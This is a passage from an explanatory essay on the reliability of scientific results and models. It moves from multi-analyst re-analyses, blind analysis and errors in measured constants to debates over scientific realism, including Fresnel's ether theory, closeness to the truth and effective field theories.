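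About 74% of the re-analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% within 0.05 standard deviations of the original figure and 57% within 0.2. For experiments, 44% of re-analyses fell within the narrower range, compared with 28% for observational studies. Larger samples didn't improve agreement, which makes sense because more data doesn't settle which variables an analyst should adjust for.

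For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. If each re-analysis had had a 74% chance of agreeing, whatever the claim, five analysts would all have agreed only 22% of the time. So some claims probably hold under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend on how the data are analysed. The re-analysts also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original reports. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* suggests that the original researchers may have favoured large effects, the re-analysts may have favoured small ones, or both.

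The spread between analysts measures how much a result depends on choices that competent people make differently. Standard errors leave this out, because they are calculated as if the analyst's choices were fixed. But critics argue that some of the spread comes from analysts answering different questions. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl re-analysed the football data in 2021 and concluded that the teams had interpreted a vague question in different ways. For example, a team that compares only players in the same position is asking whether referees treat similar players differently. A team that ignores position also counts any effect of dark-skinned players playing more often in positions where fouls are common, and both teams can be right. When Auspurg and Brüderl specified the question precisely, the results fell within a narrow range.

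Some analyses may also be mistaken. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* stresses that different conclusions don't reflect a lack of competence. In Aczel and colleagues' data, analysts who rated their own expertise higher did not get results closer to the original ones. That finding is only partly reassuring, because most of the analysts rated themselves highly and a result close to the original can still be wrong.

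A narrow spread does not show that a result is correct, either. If 29 teams analysed Simon Newcomb's timings of light, they would probably agree closely and all be wrong, because the fault was in the measurements.

### Errors larger than scientists admit

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, and the values that experts had recommended, with later and more accurate ones. The later values fell outside the stated uncertainties much more often than they should have. For example, in 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. In 1941 he lowered it to 299,776, again with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so the revised figure was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty and was less accurate than the one it replaced.

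Several measurements in the 1930s had agreed on a value that was too low. Results can cluster like this even when everyone is honest. Physicists who get an unexpected value look for mistakes, and usually find some because every experiment has them, while those who get the expected value are more likely to stop and publish. The mistakes that survive are therefore the ones that push results towards the accepted figure. The published values then agree better than they should, which makes the accepted figure look more certain than it is.

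Re-analysis can make this worse, because researchers mostly look for errors in data sets whose results surprise them. The early trend in the satellite record, for example, conflicted with both thermometers and climate models, which gave people a reason to look for faults. They found real ones, but few people would have looked as hard if the trend had been 0.15 from the start.

### Blind analysis and open data

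Physicists try to prevent this with blind analysis, in which they hide the final result from themselves until they have settled every step of the method. They might add a secret number to the data, for instance, or use a clock whose exact rate only outsiders know, as Fermilab's muon team did. They then publish the result whether or not they like it. Wong describes a blind analysis of the expansion rate that updated a 2025 version by adding lensed quasars, using sharper images for some of them and changing the simulation that corrects for matter along the line of sight. Because the analysis was blind, the researchers couldn't have made these changes to get a value they preferred. Adame and colleagues also ran tests on DESI's data while the results were hidden.

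Blinding works less well for re-analysis than for new data, because researchers already know the old result. They can still hide from themselves how each correction changes the result until they have decided which corrections to make. Blinding only keeps researchers' preferences out of the analysis, so it wouldn't have revealed that the satellites were sinking, an effect nobody had thought of when the Alabama team designed its method.

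Outsiders are more likely to find such errors, but they need the raw records to do so. Efstathiou used the public DES data to raise his doubts about calibration. When Popovic and colleagues began their re-analysis, they found that the public release lacked some of the files on systematic errors, so they completed it and made the software easier to use. The Pioneer telemetry was harder to get, because researchers had to recover it decades after the probes sent it. They needed it to calculate a probe's temperature at each point on its journey.

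Open data also make it easier for researchers to re-analyse them until they get the answer they want. If an analyst tries twenty defensible and independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of finding it anyway, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Tests on the same data aren't fully independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Researchers can limit this by committing to a method in advance and reporting every version they tried. Readers can ask whether the reason for a correction is independent of the result. Engineers can track a satellite's height without knowing anything about temperature trends, and astronomers can compare telescopes by looking at white dwarfs. It also helps if corrections move results in both directions, as they did with the supernovae.

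These checks are useful when people accuse scientists of wanting a particular answer. In 2016 Mears and Wentz revised their record for a thicker layer of the atmosphere, mainly by improving the correction for the time of day, and its warming trend from 1979 to 2014 rose by 60%. The Niskanen Center's *study revised satellite temperature record shows faster warming* notes that some people insinuated that they had set out to find warming, and calls this doubtful. The size of the change doesn't prove this either way, since a real error can be large. The new trend was 0.125°C per decade, while another group had 0.103 and the Alabama team had 0.052. All three used data from the same satellites, so anyone who quoted only one trend, with its own error bar, would have understated the uncertainty.

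## Whether a successful model shows what exists

The satellite teams disagreed about how fast the air was warming, but no one doubted that the air existed. Cosmologists, by contrast, know of dark energy only as part of a model that fits their observations. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's success in this sense is a good reason to believe in something nobody can observe.

Scientific realists think a successful model often does show what exists. *Antirealism in sheep's clothing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Alyssa Ney's definition of realists as people who believe that the best scientific theories are at least approximately true and that the entities in them exist roughly as described. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be inexplicable. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the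 success of science a miracle". For example, physicists have calculated and measured the strength of the electron's magnetism, and the two figures agree to about one part in a trillion. Realists argue that this would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing like an electron existed.

P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender objected in 2004 that the argument also depends on how common false theories are. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 theories are approximately true, and all 10 succeed. If 5% of the other 990 succeed by luck, about 50 false theories will succeed, so only one successful theory in six will be approximately true. If the success is so striking that only 0.1% of false theories would achieve it, the figure rises to ten in eleven. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the realists' argument is clearly stronger if they count only exact or surprising predictions as success.

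Bas van Fraassen proposed an alternative called constructive empiricism in 1980. In his view, a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is right about everything people can observe, including things nobody has observed yet. Jupiter's moons count as observable, since someone could travel there and look, but electrons don't. A constructive empiricist doesn't deny that electrons exist, but thinks physicists can do all their work without deciding whether they do.

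Van Fraassen explained the success of science by comparing theories to species. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the surviving ones are successful. This explains why textbooks are full of successful theories, but not why a particular theory goes on to predict things that nobody considered when choosing it. He also has to leave the agreement between Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number unexplained. He accepts this because he doesn't think explaining something well makes a theory more likely to be true. Most scientists would find that hard to accept, since they infer unseen causes all the time.

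### Successful theories of things that don't exist

The best-known argument against realism comes from history. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing. They include theories about the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance chemists thought was released by burning), caloric (a fluid of heat) and the ether, which physicists thought carried light as air carries sound.

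The ether is the hardest case for realists. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition with a theory of light as waves in the ether. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, calculated that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Laudan adds that ether theories did better in the nineteenth century than atomic theories, although atoms exist and the ether doesn't. He also cites theories that were right about what exists but failed for a long time, such as Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents.

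Some realists answer that their argument covers only mature sciences. Laudan replies that they usually define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which makes part of their claim true by definition. Requiring a surprising prediction is a better test, because a theory can fail it. This test seems to rule out the humours and the crystalline spheres, but the ether theory passes it. Realists therefore need to show that Fresnel succeeded because of parts of his theory that later physicists kept.

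### Fresnel's equations without the ether

Glass reflects some of the light that falls on it and lets the rest through. In the 1820s Fresnel worked out how much it reflects. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and t the corresponding angle inside the glass. If light travels n times as fast in air as in glass, then sin i = n sin t.

Take light that vibrates parallel to the surface. If the incoming wave has height 1, the reflected wave r and the transmitted wave s, Fresnel's first assumption was that the vibrations match on the two sides of the surface:

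1 + r = s

He also assumed that no energy disappears. On his theory the ether is denser in glass, which is why light slows down there, and conserving energy requires

(1 − r²) cos i = ns² cos t

Dividing this equation by the previous one gives

(1 − r) cos i = n(1 + r) cos t

and therefore

r = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

For light that vibrates at right angles to this, he got tan(i − t)/tan(i + t). Squaring each ratio gives the share of light that the glass reflects. With n = 1.5 and light arriving at 45 degrees, the glass reflects 9.2% of the light vibrating parallel to the surface and 0.8% of the other kind. At 56.3 degrees it reflects none of the other kind, so a photographer at that angle can remove the glare from a window with a polarising filter.

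In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as waves of electricity and magnetism. He still believed in an ether, but physicists gave it up in the early twentieth century and kept his equations. In Maxwell's theory, 1 + r = s holds because the electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides. The equation (1 − r) cos i = n(1 + r) cos t holds because the same is true of the magnetic field along the surface. Fresnel's formulas follow from these two equations as before.

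John Worrall used this case in 1989 to defend structural realism, the view that we should believe what a successful theory implies about how things are related, but not what it implies about their nature. According to Stemeroff (2022), Worrall thought this view could explain the success of science and also allow for the fact that theories get abandoned. Stathis Psillos objected that scientists may keep old equations simply because it is practical, but that wouldn't explain why Fresnel's equations still match measurements.

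In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a more serious objection, that we know very little about the world if we know only its structure. Relations can be defined on any collection of things to give it any structure, as long as there are enough things. To avoid this problem, structural realists have to specify which relations they mean, and then they are describing more than structure.

Fresnel's derivation suggests that more of his theory than the equations survived. He was right that something in light vibrates across the ray, has the same component along the surface on both sides, and carries energy that is conserved. His picture of the ether as an elastic solid was a hindrance, because in a real elastic solid the vibrations perpendicular to the surface would also have to match, a condition Fresnel ignored. When George Green included it in the 1830s, his formula for the second kind of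 light differed from Fresnel's and fitted the observations less well. The electric field perpendicular to the surface does change abruptly there, so Fresnel was right to leave the condition out.

Saatsi (2005) studied the change from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's and proposed that realists should believe in the properties that produce a theory's success. Quite different things could have those properties. The proposal seems right about light, but physicists of the time didn't separate the properties from the ether. Laudan recalls that Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in science.

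### What "approximately true" means

Many realists would call Fresnel's theory approximately true. Laudan complains that they rarely define the phrase, and so can't show that approximately true theories should succeed.

In 1963, Karl Popper tried to define closeness to the truth. He counted theory A as closer than theory B if A has every true consequence of B and no false consequence that B lacks, and the two theories differ in their true consequences or their false ones. Suppose Mars's year is exactly 1.88 Earth years, and A puts it at 1.9 and B at 3. A is obviously better, but by Popper's definition it is no closer to the truth than B, because it has a false consequence that B lacks, namely that the year lasts 1.9 Earth years.

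In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this happens to every false theory. If A is false, it has some false consequence f. There are then two ways in which A could beat B:

- A has a true consequence t that B lacks. But then "t and f" is a false consequence of A, and B lacks that too.
- B has a false consequence g that A lacks. But then B implies "g or not f", which is true because f is false. A doesn't imply it, because A implies f and would therefore have to imply g.

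Any improvement of one kind brings a loss of the other, so a false theory can never be closer to the truth than another theory.

Most philosophers who still work on the problem measure how far a theory's description of the world is from the true description. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather has three. Miller objected that the count depends on vocabulary. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The real weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, the first forecast has three mistakes, and the second has only one, the temperature.

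A farmer deciding whether to water her crops has a good reason to prefer the word "rainy" to "Minnesotan", even though logic alone can't show that it is better. Closeness to the truth seems to depend on which respects matter, just as a model's domain of validity depends on its purpose. Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, recommends giving up on a general definition of closeness to the truth and working out what each theory gets right. Physicists can do this for Newton's theory of gravity by comparing it with Einstein's, but today's most fundamental theories have no successor to compare them with.

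### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the earlier evidence equally well. Present scientists have probably missed some too. If so, ruling out every known rival to a theory is weak evidence that the theory is true. Stanford also asks realists to identify the trustworthy parts of a theory before it is replaced, since anyone can pick out the surviving parts afterward.

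*Scientific Realism, Antirealism, and the Future* discusses the reply that the failures of older theories may be a poor guide to current ones, because scientists have produced most of their work in recent decades and their theories have been quite stable over that time. The reply has some force, but Newton's theory was stable for over two centuries, and Mercury's orbit became a serious threat to it only when Einstein thought of a rival.

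Stanford's argument works best against theories that scientists accept mainly because they have ruled out the alternatives they know of. It is weaker against atomic theory, because a rival theory would have to explain why so many unrelated experiments give the same count of atoms.

### Theories that mark their own limits

Physicists may have a way to meet Stanford's demand. An effective field theory describes fields or particles only below a certain energy, and physicists can estimate from its mathematics roughly where it will fail. Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of radioactive decay, a standard example, treats the decay as four particles meeting at a point. The strength of this interaction is a measured constant, 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². (One GeV, a billion electronvolts, is about the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) The square root of the constant's inverse is about 290 GeV. At energies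 of this order, some probabilities calculated from the theory rise above 100%, so the theory has to fail by that point.

In 1983 physicists found the particle missing from the model, the W boson, which has a mass of about 80 GeV. But a muon's decay involves only about 0.1 GeV of energy, so leaving out the W changes the calculated decay rate by about one part in a million.

Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, shows that physicists can treat Newton's gravity in the same way. They choose a short distance r₀ and add every correction that the theory's symmetries allow:

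acceleration = (GM/r²)(1 + a₁r₀/r + a₂(r₀/r)² + …)

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on come from experiment. If they are all about 1, the corrections are tiny when r is much larger than r₀, but at r₀ they are all equally large and their sum is infinite. In general relativity, r₀ is about 3 kilometres for the Sun. Mercury is about 58 million kilometres away, so r₀/r is only 5 × 10⁻⁸, but setting a₁ to 3 still reproduces Einstein's formula for the extra turning of a planet's orbit, including Mercury's 43 arcseconds per century. For the Earth, r₀ is about 9 millimetres, and the same correction would turn the Moon's orbit by only 0.06 arcseconds per century, far less than Newcomb's change to the law of gravity would.

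An astronomer could have used this equation without knowing anything about curved spacetime. The unknown physics would have appeared as one small number, and Newton's predictions for slow bodies far from the Sun would have barely changed.

Fraser makes a similar argument for the Standard Model of particle physics, using the renormalization group. Physicists repeatedly absorb the effects of the shortest-distance variations in the fields into the model's parameters. Models that differ greatly at short distances end up almost the same at long ones. Fraser concludes that physicists should stay neutral about what the Standard Model implies at the shortest distances. They can believe what it implies about how the fields at well-separated points vary together, because unknown physics would hardly change these correlations. Porter Williams, in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, similarly criticises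 philosophers for asking what the world would be like if a theory were true in every respect, when they already know it isn't.

Laura Ruetsche replies in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) that this only makes the sceptic's doubts "retreat a level". The method shows that a result survives changes within a certain family of theories, but the true theory may not belong to that family. Fraser admits this is a real concern for theories of quantum gravity. Many unconceived theories would make no difference at tested energies, so the method narrows Stanford's problem, but it doesn't remove it.

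Rivat asks what exactly these realists believe in. The Standard Model describes continuous fields, with a value at every point, so it contains infinitely many details at distances where physicists expect it to fail. He argues that such a description isn't even approximately accurate. This seems too strict, since fluid mechanics also treats water as continuous and is still right about its pressure and flow. Rivat's point about correlations is stronger. Physicists usually define them through the results of collisions, as Fraser acknowledges, so someone who believes only in correlations may believe no more than a constructive empiricist does. By contrast, Saatsi (2022) objects in *(In)effective realism?* that another version of the view accepts too many things as real.

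Whether effective theories explain anything is a separate question. King (2025), in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, argues that Fermi's theory can explain the muon's decay by standing in for the Standard Model. The Standard Model explains the decay, and physicists can use it to check that what Fermi's theory leaves out makes no significant difference.

This justification isn't available when the fuller theory is unknown. To look for new physics, physicists add to the Standard Model every extra term that its symmetries allow. King counts 2,499 at the order they usually study, each with an adjustable number, and no known theory shows which ones to drop. He concludes only that the Standard Model's explanations need a different defence. Similarly, realists can show why Fermi's theory worked because they know about the W boson, but for the Standard Model they have to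 assume something about undiscovered physics.

### Incompatible models and false laws

Some successful models contradict each other. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid to explain how it splits, and as a set of particles in separate shells to explain why nuclei with 50 or 82 neutrons are unusually stable. A nucleus can't literally be both. Ronald Giere, who called his view perspectivism, compared models to colour vision. The colours people see depend partly on their eyes, but they aren't made up. He thought scientists can claim only that the world is a certain way according to a particular model or instrument. Michela Massimi, who defends a more realist version, thinks scientists use models from different perspectives to work out what is possible, and can judge the results of one perspective from another.

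Critics reply that the nucleus behaves like a liquid drop in some respects and like a set of shells in others, and that this is an ordinary fact about nuclei that doesn't depend on a perspective. They seem right about this case, but physicists needed both models to discover the fact.

Nancy Cartwright goes further, arguing in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that fundamental laws are true only of the objects in models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* compares this to truth in a novel. In *Jaws* it is true that a shark terrorises the island of Amity, but Amity doesn't exist. Newton's law of gravity implies that two protons attract each other, yet their electrical repulsion is about 10³⁶ times stronger, so they fly apart. Cartwright concludes that the law doesn't describe what real protons do. Most physicists would answer that it describes one of two forces, and that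 adding the two gives the right motion.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most realists also think that models can be true to different degrees. Ignoring friction is a bad approximation for iron sliding on iron but a much better one for skis on ice. Cartwright herself believes in electrons, because she thinks scientists can establish a cause without an exact law for it.

Other philosophers defend false models as aids to understanding. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, borrows an example from Angela Potochnik. To model water just before a drop breaks away from a tap, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The simplified equations show why drops of different liquids have the same shape as they break off. Potochnik thinks scientists need such idealizations because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks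 the idealizations would be useful even to someone who could solve the full equations for every drop, because the details would hide the pattern.

Such a person could presumably find the pattern by comparing solutions with and without gravity. She would then know that gravity hardly affects a drop's shape at the moment it breaks, which is true. Realists can therefore agree that a false model helps people understand drops, as long as it leads them to truths like this one. Elgin also defends economists who treat car buyers as perfectly rational, arguing that individual departures from rationality cancel out. That defense fails if most buyers make the same mistake, such as underestimating the cost of fuel, because the average will then be wrong too.

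### "Only a model"

A model that is false in some respect can still give reliable results, though people sometimes dismiss even well-tested ones as "only a model". Tide tables rely on Newton's theory of gravity, and sailors had good reason to keep trusting them after Einstein showed in 1915 that the theory was only approximate.

None of the critics of realism supports dismissing a well-tested model because it is an approximation. A constructive empiricist who accepts a theory believes its predictions about everything observable, including tomorrow's high tide. Laudan grants that science is largely successful and disputes only the realist explanation of that success. Stanford's doubts about unseen entities are no reason to expect a well-tested forecast to fail. Cartwright is most sceptical about fundamental laws, and in later work she argues that the models that represent the world are those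 built from measurements of particular systems. Elgin defends false models because they reveal something real.

People who reject one model also tend to rely on another without noticing. For example, those who cited the satellite temperature record against climate models relied on a data model that turned out to be faulty.

Someone who knows only that a model is inexact can't tell whether its prediction is too high or too low. Suppose a model predicts that a river will crest at 3 metres, and its past errors have typically been half a metre. The town should prepare for 3.5 metres, even though the crest could also be 2.5. A resident would have no good reason to reject the forecast just because the model leaves out the fish, but would have one if a dam upstream had just failed, because the model was tested on a river with the dam intact.
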